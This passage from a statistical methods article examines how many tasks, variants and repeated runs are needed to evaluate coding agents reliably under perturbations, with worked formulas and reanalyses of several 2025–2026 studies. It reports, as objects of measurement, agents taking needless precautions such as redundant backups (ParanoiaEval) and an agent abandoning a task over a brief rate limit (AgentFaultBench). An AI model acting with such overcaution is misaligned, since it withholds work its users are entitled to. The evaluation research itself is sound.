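| Pro, OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points | 4.2 (Kimi) |

A configuration here is one model in one harness on one benchmark. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations and rose by less than a point in the other three. The 95% interval for the loss excluded zero in six configurations. If the changes had no effect, we would expect about one such interval among the 16.

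Results for individual tasks are much less certain. Eight pairings and 54 tasks give 432 comparisons, and only 14 of their intervals exclude zero. Exact 95% intervals would exclude zero in about 22 of the 432 by chance. The intervals in this study are conservative for tasks that an agent nearly always solves, so fewer false alarms are expected, but 14 is still too few to be confident in any particular one. At least two of the 14 were improvements, including a task from the plotting library Seaborn on which MiniMax in OpenCode did 55 points better with the altered code.

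Taken together, though, the 432 comparisons are strong evidence of a small average effect. The success rate was lower with altered code in 144 comparisons, higher in 79 and unchanged in the rest. If altering the code had no effect, we would expect 111.5 of the 223 differences to be decreases, with a standard deviation of √223/2 ≈ 7.5. The observed 144 is more than four standard deviations higher.

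A few tasks account for much of the largest loss. Opus in mini-SWE-agent lost 50, 40 and 35 points on three of the Pro tasks, which contribute

(50 + 40 + 35)/26 = 4.8

of its 6.7 points. The 50-point loss was on Element Web, a chat application written mainly in TypeScript, although the 14 changes apply only to Python files. Decoys in those files might have turned up in the agent's searches, but chance may also have played a part, since this is among the most extreme of 432 results.

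The perturbation raised costs more consistently than it lowered success. On Verified, successful runs cost more in every pairing, by 4.0% to 22.9%, and all eight intervals exclude zero. On Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent. Step counts on Verified rose by at most 9.9%, so agents also processed more text at each step. Opus in mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps on Verified, but it wrote more than twice as much per step and cost 4.0% more overall.

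### Does the harness change which model is most robust?

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that no single ranking of models by robustness holds across harnesses or benchmarks. On Verified, Qwen lost the fewest points of the four models in mini-SWE-agent (0.2) and the most in OpenCode (5.5), while MiniMax lost more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7) than in OpenCode (0.5).

The order of four estimates can easily change by chance. To show that the harness affects a model's robustness, researchers need an interval for the difference between two losses. The paper gives an interval for each loss but none for the differences.

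We can estimate the missing intervals from the published results. No pairing of model and harness had a significant loss on both benchmarks, so the six significant losses belong to six different pairings. At most four of these used OpenCode, which means that at least one model besides Opus had a significant loss in mini-SWE-agent. None of the other losses in that harness exceeded about 2.8 points. For a loss of 2.8 points to be significant, its standard error can be at most

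2.8/1.96 = 1.4 points.

If a standard error of 1.4 points is typical for a loss, the difference between two losses has a standard error of 1.4 × √2 = 2.0 points and must exceed about 3.9 points to be significant. The difference between Qwen's losses in the two harnesses exceeds this threshold at 5.3 points, while MiniMax's difference is only 2.2 points. On Pro, the averages imply that Opus lost between 2.0 and 3.5 points in OpenCode, compared with 6.7 in mini-SWE-agent, so its difference is between 3.2 and 4.7 points, which is close to the threshold.

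Showing that two models' ranking reverses between harnesses is harder than showing an interaction, meaning that the harness affects the models differently. In OpenCode, Qwen lost 5.0 points more than MiniMax, or 2.5 standard errors. In mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax lost 2.5 points more than Qwen, or 1.25 standard errors. The gap between them therefore shifted by 7.5 points, with a standard error of 2.8, which is fair evidence of an interaction. But the two models may be equally robust in mini-SWE-agent, in which case their ranking would not reverse. This is also the most striking of 12 possible comparisons between pairs of models, so chance may have exaggerated the difference.

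The number of significant losses doesn't show that configurations differ either. The average loss over all 16 is 2.2 points. If every configuration truly lost 2.2 points and the standard error were 1.4, each would have about a 35% chance of a significant result, so we would expect 5.6 significant losses, and there were six. The spread of the losses is better evidence that configurations differ. Their standard deviation is at least 2.1 points, more than the 1.4 expected from noise. But the typical standard error could be closer to 1.8, in which case a spread this large would be unremarkable.

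The claim that the simpler harness is consistently more robust also rests on small differences. Averaged over four models, OpenCode lost 0.5 points more than the simpler harness on Verified and 1.8 more on Pro. The standard error of each difference is about 1 point, so neither is significant. The costs on Pro show the same pattern, which makes the claim more plausible for that benchmark, but Opus lost more on Pro in the simpler harness.

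All these intervals measure how much the results would vary if the same 54 tasks were rerun, but not how much they would vary with other tasks. Three tasks account for most of the loss for Opus on Pro, so 26 different tasks from the same benchmark might have given a very different figure. A change in the ranking between the two benchmarks may also reflect the particular tasks chosen from each.

### What a single-trial version would have shown

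Suppose the researchers had run each pairing once on every clean task and once on one variant of it. They would have needed 864 runs, a twentieth of the actual number. Run noise in both the clean and the perturbed runs would then affect the measured loss. For OpenCode on Verified, where the average success rates were 81.2% and 79.3%, treating every task as equally difficult gives an upper bound on the standard deviation of the loss:

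√[(0.812 × 0.188 + 0.793 × 0.207)/28] = 0.106, or 10.6 points.

The upper bounds for the other three combinations of harness and benchmark are 8.6, 11.9 and 11.6 points. The true figures are lower because some of this variance comes from differences in difficulty. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, run noise made up 23% to 44% of the total variance. The same proportions here would give a standard deviation from run noise of about 4 to 8 points, compared with an average loss of 2.2 points and a maximum of 6.7.

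A single-trial version would almost certainly have missed even the largest loss. McNemar's exact test needs at least six changed results, all in the same direction, to reach significance. With 26 tasks and noise at the upper end of this range, about four results would change between two identical runs, in both directions. Combining all 432 pairs would not have been enough to detect the average loss of 2.2 points, because its standard error would have been nearly 2 points.

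With one run per condition, the robustness rankings would have been close to random. Even if Qwen really loses 5 points more than MiniMax in OpenCode, single runs would put them in the wrong order about 29% of the time, based on the standard error of 1.4 points in the 20-run study. Rankings by success rate are more stable. In the full study, perturbing the code left the order of the models unchanged in three of the four harness-benchmark combinations. In the fourth, two models whose clean scores differed by 0.2 points swapped places.

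Twenty runs per condition are still too few to detect moderate effects on single tasks. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that only changes of roughly 25 percentage points or more can be significant. An agent that solves the clean task in all 20 runs would have to fail at least five of the 20 variants for the drop to be significant. If it solves the clean task about half the time, the required change is about 31 points. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% in an agent's success rate on one task would take far more than 20 runs per condition.

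### Noise that appears only when a tool fails

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), which tests whether advice helps agents recover from tool failures, shows that results on a clean task can give no indication of how noisy results are on the perturbed version. This Gupta is not the one who created *ReliabilityBench*. The agents worked in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, where they had to read some files, create one issue (a record of a problem), write a report and verify the result. The main comparison covered nine such tasks, three older OpenAI models and two agent frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, and repeated every setup once.

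In two of the six conditions, the tools rejected changes for one or five seconds, as a server does when it receives too many requests. When an agent tried to finish with steps undone, the harness could give it another turn. One version of the harness added a neutral reminder that the agent could continue, and another added advice listing the unfinished steps.

With GPT-4o mini under these temporary rejections, repeated runs disagreed in 2 of 36 pairs with the neutral reminder and in 14 of 36 pairs with the advice. The 95% intervals are roughly 2% to 18% and 25% to 55%, if we treat the pairs as independent. On the clean tasks, none of the 18 pairs disagreed in either version.

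The advice ended with the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." In all 20 cases where the agent succeeded with the reminder and failed with the advice, it made no further tool calls and reported that a rate limit had stopped it. It may have mistaken a rejection that lasted a few seconds for a permanent one. On other runs it tried again and finished the task. Gupta cautions that another part of the message could have caused the failures.

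The size of the effect varied widely between repetitions. Under the temporary rejections, the advice reduced the agent's successes by a net 12 out of 36 in the first repetition and 6 out of 36 in the second. A single-trial study would have shown harm either way, but it could have estimated the drop at either 33 or 17 percentage points.

Over both repetitions and all six conditions, the agent did worse with the advice in 20 pairs and better in 2. McNemar's test, which treats the pairs as independent, gives P = 0.0001. But the pairs come from only nine related tasks, and with each task as the unit, P rises to 0.016, or 0.047 after correction for testing three models. The tasks come from three families, and a test that treats each family as the unit can't give a P-value below 0.25. More repetitions of the same nine tasks wouldn't lower that limit.

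A separate experiment with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, provides some support. The agent did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 pairs and better in none. All 17 came when the server rejected several changes in a row.

A model can have a low success rate and still give consistent results. With the neutral reminder, GPT-4.1 succeeded in only 67 of 200 runs, yet both runs had the same outcome in all 95 of its repeated pairs. If it had a 33.5% chance of success on every run, about 45% of the pairs would have had one success and one failure. It evidently nearly always succeeded in some setups and nearly always failed in the rest.

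Two repetitions can show that a setup is unstable, but Gupta notes that they can't identify the process that causes the variation. The runs also happened at different times, so changes at the company hosting the model could have contributed.

### A large effect measured three times

One run can be enough when an effect is large and the test has many tasks. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) studies unnecessary caution in coding agents, such as making backups of files that version control already protects. It uses 200 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one fact. For example, only one version of an instruction includes "I will add the tests myself". An agent that takes this fact into account should write fewer tests in that version.

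Another language model judges whether the agent takes the precaution that the fact makes unnecessary. The design is paired like a perturbation test, though it doesn't measure loss of task success. The researchers tested eight models, four in Claude Code and four in Codex, and ran everything three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. The table shows how many percentage points each agent's rate of taking the precaution fell when the fact was present.

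| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 21.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.5 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 5.0 |

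The three estimates of the effect stayed within 1.5 points of each other for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but varied by 5.0 to 8.5 points for the other six models. The average range across all eight is 5.4 points. The range of three independent, normally distributed values averages 1.69 standard deviations, so the effect measured in a single run has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. With that much noise, three estimates would fall within 1.5 points of each other about 6% of the time. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 may be more repeatable than the other models, or their close agreement may be due to chance.

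Any one of the three runs would have shown that every model responds to the fact. The smallest of the 24 estimates is 15.5 points, almost five standard deviations from zero. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the effect shifted systematically from run to run (P = 0.43).

The ranking of the models was much less stable, even though the setup didn't change. Between the first run and the third, Luna's effect fell from third-largest to seventh, while Terra's rose from fifth to second. Only Haiku, which had the largest effect, kept its rank.

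Results for parts of the test varied even more. In 50 of the task pairs, the added fact was that another person or system was already handling the risk. Luna took the unnecessary precaution in 16% of these tasks in the first run, 2% in the second and 22% in the third. The second run alone would have made Luna look like the best of the eight models on these tasks, but in the third it came fifth. The judge assessed each run separately, so some of this variation may come from the judge rather than the agent.

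## How many tasks, variants and runs does a test need?

The answer depends on what the researchers want to find out.

| Question | Where the runs should go |
|---|---|
| How much does a kind of perturbation hurt on average? | Many tasks, with a fresh variant for each perturbed run |
| Does this old draft make the agent fail on this folder? | Dozens of runs of this folder with the draft, and dozens without it |
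| How consistent are the agent's results? | At least two identical runs of each of many tasks |
| Which model is best, or most robust? | Many tasks in several harnesses |

Researchers also have to decide whether their conclusion is about the tasks they tested or about similar tasks in general. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two goals. If an agent runs N times on each of M tasks, the variance of its average score is

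(variance of p between tasks)/M + (average of p(1 − p) over tasks)/(M × N).

The first term matters only for conclusions about other tasks, and more runs of the same tasks don't reduce it. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 53 questions from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark. The 95% interval for its accuracy is 52.9% to 71.7%, because another 53 questions might be easier or harder. For these 53 questions alone, the uncertainty from run noise is only about 0.8 points either way.

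With a fixed total of M × N runs, the second term stays the same however researchers divide them, so the variance is smallest with one run of each of as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 runs, the standard error is 68% lower for 100 tasks run four times each than for ten tasks run 40 times each. They assume that differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as run noise, a higher ratio than they found for any agent they tested. At the lowest ratio in their results, 0.44, the standard error would still be 61% lower.

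### Fresh variants or repeated ones

Researchers can add an old draft to the expense folder in many ways, with different names, dates and amounts. Each variant has its own success probability, p. Let σ² be the variance of p across variants of one task, and let ν be the average run noise, p(1 − p), within a variant. Suppose researchers make R perturbed runs, K on each of R/K variants.

The average of K runs on one variant has variance σ² + ν/K, because the variant may be unusually easy or hard and the runs add noise. Averaging over R/K independent variants divides this by R/K:

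variance = (σ² + ν/K) / (R/K) = (Kσ² + ν)/R.

Take σ² = 0.02, ν = 0.15 and R = 20. These values describe an agent that passes about 78% of its perturbed runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points between variants. The standard error is

K = 1: √[(0.02 + 0.15)/20] = 0.092, or 9.2 points

K = 5: √[(0.10 + 0.15)/20] = 0.112, or 11.2 points.

Running a single variant 20 times would give 16.6 points. With five runs per variant, researchers would need 30 runs to match the precision of 20 runs, each on a new variant. For estimating the average effect with a given total number of runs, one run per variant is always at least as good as several.

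Mahmud and colleagues used this design for their altered code. Their variants ranged from a single local edit to changes throughout a project, so σ² could well have been large on some tasks.

The formula treats variants as free, which is nearly true when a program generates them. If people have to review each one, repeating variants can be cheaper. Suppose a variant costs as much as c runs to build and check. For a fixed total cost, the variance is then smallest at about

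K = √(cν/σ²),

or one run if this is below 1. In the example, a variant that costs as much as two runs would justify about four runs on each.

One run per variant can't separate σ² from ν, just as one run per task can't separate differences between tasks from run noise, so researchers have to run some variants twice. Two runs on the same variant disagree with average probability 2ν, and two runs on different variants of the same task disagree with average probability 2(σ² + ν). Half the difference between the two observed disagreement rates therefore estimates σ².

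In the example, the rates are 30% and 34%, and detecting such a small difference would take roughly 2,000 pairs of each kind. If the spread were larger, with σ² at 0.10 and ν at 0.07, the rates would be 14% and 34%, and about 70 pairs of each kind would usually be enough.

### How many clean runs to make

When several perturbation families share the same clean runs, those runs should get a larger share of the budget, because an error in the clean score affects every family's loss.

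Suppose researchers make m clean runs of each task and R perturbed runs for each of F families. If every run has variance v, each family's loss on that task has variance v(1/m + 1/R). An extra clean run reduces the sum of these variances over all families by about Fv/m², while an extra perturbed run reduces it by about v/R². The best division makes the two reductions equal, which gives

m = √F × R.

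With twelve families, the clean condition should get √12, or about 3.5, times as many runs as each family.

Xu and colleagues compared all twelve families with the same single clean run of each task, so each loss generally had a variance of 2v per task. Three more clean runs would have increased the runs per task by 23%, from 13 to 16, and lowered this variance to 1.25v. The variance of the average loss over all twelve families would have fallen proportionally more, from 1.08v to 0.33v. If only this average matters, half of all runs should be clean.

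### Detecting a difference of a given size

A power analysis calculates how much data researchers need for a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues provide one for comparing two agents on SWE-bench Verified. They measure the amount of data in complete passes over the benchmark's 500 tasks, so one pass is 500 runs.

If an agent's score varies between passes with standard deviation s, the difference between two agents' averages over n passes has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% significance level, researchers need Δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times as large as this. Solving for n gives

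n = 2 × (2.80 × s/Δ)².

With s = 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 passes to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. That is 9,000 and 36,000 runs for the two agents together. For a 1-point difference, each agent needs 8 passes at the lowest standard deviation in their tests (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8 points). The formula assumes that researchers already know s. If they estimate it from the same passes, they need about one more pass per agent.

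These numbers apply to conclusions about the same 500 tasks. If the clean and perturbed scores are equally noisy, the numbers also apply to the average loss on those tasks, which is the clean score minus the perturbed score.

Comparing two models' losses is harder than comparing their clean scores. If each score has variance v, the difference between two clean scores has variance 2v. Each loss already has variance 2v, so the difference between two losses has variance 4v. Detecting a 2-point difference between losses would take about 18 passes in each of four cells, or 36,000 runs, compared with 9,000 for the same difference between clean scores.

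Single runs can detect only larger differences. Liu and Han calculate that one run per task on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two harnesses. On 45 tasks, the same design would have only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 13 points, and the chance would not reach 80% for any difference. Only about six of the 45 tasks changed outcome between two runs, and McNemar's exact test requires at least six such changes for a significant result.

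### Reaching a verdict on one task

A verdict on one task can't borrow precision from other tasks. If the clean and perturbed success probabilities are p and q, the number of runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the drop is about

n = 2.80² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Suppose the old draft lowers the agent's probability of totaling the expense folder correctly from 0.9 to 0.6. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.33/0.09, or about 29 runs with the draft and 29 without it. An exact test needs several more. For a drop from 0.95 to 0.85, the formula gives about 137 runs in each condition. Even if the drop were from 0.9 to 0.6 on every task, a budget of 1,200 runs would cover only about 20 tasks.

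Researchers should use the same draft in every perturbed run if they want to judge this draft, and a different one each time if they want to judge the effect of old drafts in general on the folder. They can use single trials to choose which tasks to study this closely, but that choice favors chance results, so they should base their conclusions only on the new runs.

### Measuring consistency

Two runs per task are enough to measure run-to-run noise if there are many tasks. If the two runs have different outcomes on 20% of 200 tasks, the standard error of that rate is only 2.8 percentage points. A score such as pass^5, the probability that five runs all succeed, needs at least five runs per task.

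Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, a measure from psychology and medicine. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = (variance between tasks) / (variance between tasks + run noise).

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that each task always ends the same way, though different tasks may end differently. An ICC of 0 means that all tasks have the same success probability and that all differences in results come from random variation between runs. Without repeated runs, researchers can estimate only the total variance, which is the ICC's denominator, and not the share that comes from differences between tasks.

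They report how the estimate settles as the number of runs increases. The table shows two of their cases, with a correction explained below.

| Runs per question | GPT-4o, hardest questions: published | Corrected | GPT-5, easiest questions: published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

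Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that 8 to 16 runs per question are enough for the easier levels of GAIA and about 32 for the hardest. But most of the decline in the published figures comes from their formula. The formula treats the variance of the task averages as the variance between tasks, but with T runs per task, run noise inflates the variance of the averages by (run noise)/T. Subtracting this amount gives the corrected columns.

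For GPT-5, the corrected figure is accurate after only two runs. For GPT-4o, it is too low at first, probably because the hardest level has only 26 questions and the agent answered few of them correctly. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also corrects the variance between cells for this bias, using cells with at least three completed runs.

An agent can have a higher ICC and still be less consistent from run to run. On the hardest questions, GPT-5 had an ICC of 0.63 and GPT-4o had 0.30, which Mustahsan and colleagues read as an improvement in consistency. But their figures imply that run noise was 0.094 for GPT-5 and 0.044 for GPT-4o, so two runs would disagree on about 19% of the questions for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4o, which nearly always failed. GPT-5's ICC is higher because its success probabilities differ much more between questions. To show how repeatable an agent is, researchers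 should report the run noise itself, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting alongside the ICC.

### Ranking models and harnesses

The best design for a ranking depends on what the researchers are ranking. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22 benchmarks, nine of them from HAL, Kapoor and colleagues' shared testing system. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to divide the variance in scores among models, tasks and harnesses.

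Their reliability coefficient for a ranking of models is

reliability = V / [V + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h)],

where t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. V is the variance between models, T the interaction between model and task, H the interaction between model and harness, and E everything else, including run noise. A reliability of 1 means that new tasks and harnesses would give the same order.

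Adding tasks reduces the terms that contain t but leaves H/h unchanged. If H equals V and researchers use two harnesses, the reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½) = 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.80. In the data Hardy and colleagues analyzed, infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.

Someone choosing among complete agents can count the harness's effect as part of each agent's performance. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairings of model and harness, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. The model-only figures are uncertain because each HAL benchmark had only two or three harnesses, very little data for estimating H. The benchmarks also rarely repeated a run, so the analysis can't show how much of E is run noise.

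Hardy and colleagues recommend a wider range of benchmarks for a ranking across different kinds of work. They project that spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

*Deployment Decision Reliability* (Srinivasan, 2026) also uses generalizability theory to study how large tests of agents on long tasks need to be. According to Liu and Han's summary, the agent accounts for less than 3% of the variance in outcomes, and the interaction between agent and task for 7% to 23%. So agents differ much more in which tasks they can do than in their average success, and a ranking based on a few tasks depends heavily on which tasks are chosen.

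A calculation shows what this implies for a fixed budget. Suppose the agent accounts for 3% of the variance, the interaction for 15% and run noise for 40%, with the rest due to the difficulty of the tasks. The last two figures are assumptions, though the 15% lies in the middle of Srinivasan's range. With 100 runs per agent, the reliability of the ranking is

100 tasks, one run each: 0.03/(0.03 + 0.15/100 + 0.40/100) = 0.85

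25 tasks, four runs each: 0.03/(0.03 + 0.15/25 + 0.40/100) = 0.75.

The same approach works for ranking models by robustness, with losses in place of scores. Losses are noisier than scores and often differ less between models, which helps explain why Mahmud and colleagues got no firm ranking even with 20 runs per condition.

Researchers can avoid ranking agents that are too close to separate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) treats each place on a leaderboard as a set of pairwise claims and checks whether the published data support them. Once uncertainty was taken into account, close comparisons were usually left unresolved and less often reversed. But more runs can't settle a disagreement about what counts as success. On one benchmark in that study, human experts' judgments put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a small language model's judgments favored GPT-4o.

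### Repeating only the baselines

Researchers who can't repeat every run can repeat just the baseline runs and use the variation between them as a noise floor for the rest. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* when they tested three ways to make coding agents cheaper: a tool for finding related code, written advice from a language model, and written advice from human developers.

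One study tested four pairings of model and harness on two sets of tasks, which gave eight baselines and 24 cells with a cost-saving method. Running all 32 three times would have taken 96 passes and cost about $7,500. Instead, the study ran each baseline three times, nine of the cost-saving cells three times as a check, and the remaining 15 once, for a total of 66 passes.

Let s be the standard deviation of a baseline's three results. The difference between a single result and the average of the three has a standard error of

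s × √(1 + 1/3) = 1.155 × s.

Hu and colleagues call an effect robust if it is at least 1.645 times this, or 1.90 × s. The threshold ranges from 1.65 to 7.60 points for task success and from 4.6% to 15.9% for cost.

An estimate of s from three results is imprecise, with a relative standard error of about 52%. If a method had no effect, its result would cross the threshold about 12% of the time in each direction, instead of the intended 5%. In the baseline with MiniMax-M3 in mini-SWE-agent, s was 3.33 points on 200 tasks, but independent runs at that success rate can't have a true standard deviation above 3.1 points. Another baseline had an s of only 0.87, which may be too low.

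A better estimate of the noise in the total would use the results on individual tasks. Running each of 200 tasks three times shows how often the agent's results on the same task disagree. This disagreement gives the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of succeeding at a task, and that average gives the noise in the total, apart from events that affect a whole run through the tasks.

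The design also assumes that the single runs are as noisy as the baselines. Hu and colleagues tested this assumption on their nine repeated cells. The standard deviation of task success was between 0.17 and 1.33 times the baseline's. For cost, the ratio was between 0.28 and 1.38 in eight cells and 2.39 in the ninth, where they used the larger noise estimate instead of the baseline's. With three runs on each side, this check can detect only very large changes in noise. A ratio of at least 2.39 would occur about 15% of the time even if the noise were equal, and if the noise had doubled, the ratio would still be below 2.39 more than half the time.

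The paper's main conclusions about cost don't depend on knowing the noise floor precisely. The developers' advice cut costs by up to 41.7%, and every effect from a single run that the paper calls robust would still be robust if the noise floor were 1.5 times as high.

The assumption is riskier in a perturbation test. A perturbation that lowers an agent's success probability from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the run noise from 0.09 to 0.24, and differences between variants add more. Researchers can reasonably use a noise floor from clean runs to test whether a perturbation has any effect, because a perturbation with no effect would leave the noise unchanged. To put an interval around the size of the loss, they also need to repeat some perturbed runs.

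### A budget of 1,200 runs

Suppose researchers have 1,200 runs to test one model in one harness. They want to measure run noise and how much distractors, misleading names and format violations hurt performance on average. If they run each task twice for each of these three perturbation families, the rule for sharing clean runs gives √3 × 2 ≈ 3.5 clean runs per task, which they round up to four.

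| Part of the test | Runs |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, four clean runs each | 400 |
| The same 100 tasks, three families, two fresh variants per family, one run each | 600 |
| A second run of 200 of these 600 variants, chosen at random | 200 |
| Total | 1,200 |

Assume that σ² is 0.02 and that run noise averages 0.15 in both conditions. Leaving aside the small gain from the repeated variants, the standard error of each family's average loss on these tasks is

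√[(0.15/4 + 0.17/2)/100] = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The standard error of the average loss over all three families is 2.6 points. The researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 10 points in one family, or about 7 points in the average. If they split the runs between two models to compare them, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points between the models' average losses.

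The four clean runs per task also show how consistent the agent is. The 200 repeated variants measure run-to-run noise under perturbation, and would probably reveal a spread between variants with a standard deviation of about 24 points or more.

A single-trial design with 300 tasks, each with one clean run and one run per family, would also use 1,200 runs. Its standard errors would be 3.3 points for one family and 2.6 for the average, so it would estimate losses just as well. It would be slightly better for conclusions about other tasks because it samples more tasks. But the researchers would need 300 good tasks and 900 variants, and they would learn nothing about run noise or the spread between variants.

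Adding families makes each result less precise. With twelve families, 1,200 runs would cover 75 tasks with four clean runs and one run per family. The standard error for each family would be 5.3 points, and no runs would be left to repeat variants.

### What to disclose

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. Mustahsan and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" that records the agent's settings, the number of runs and the scoring rules. For a perturbation test, a report should include:

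- the model, the harness, their versions and settings, and the dates of the runs;
- the oracle, including what counts as success when an input is damaged;
- how the researchers chose the tasks, built and checked the variants, and decided what to exclude;
- the number of tasks, clean runs per task, variants per task and runs per variant;
- how they scored runs that timed out or crashed, since Mustahsan and colleagues count these as failures, while Liu and Han exclude those caused by infrastructure faults;
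- the run noise in both the clean and the perturbed condition, or a plain statement that they didn't measure it;
- an interval for each loss, whether it applies to these tasks or to similar ones, and how many comparisons they made;
- the result of every run, with labels for its task and variant.
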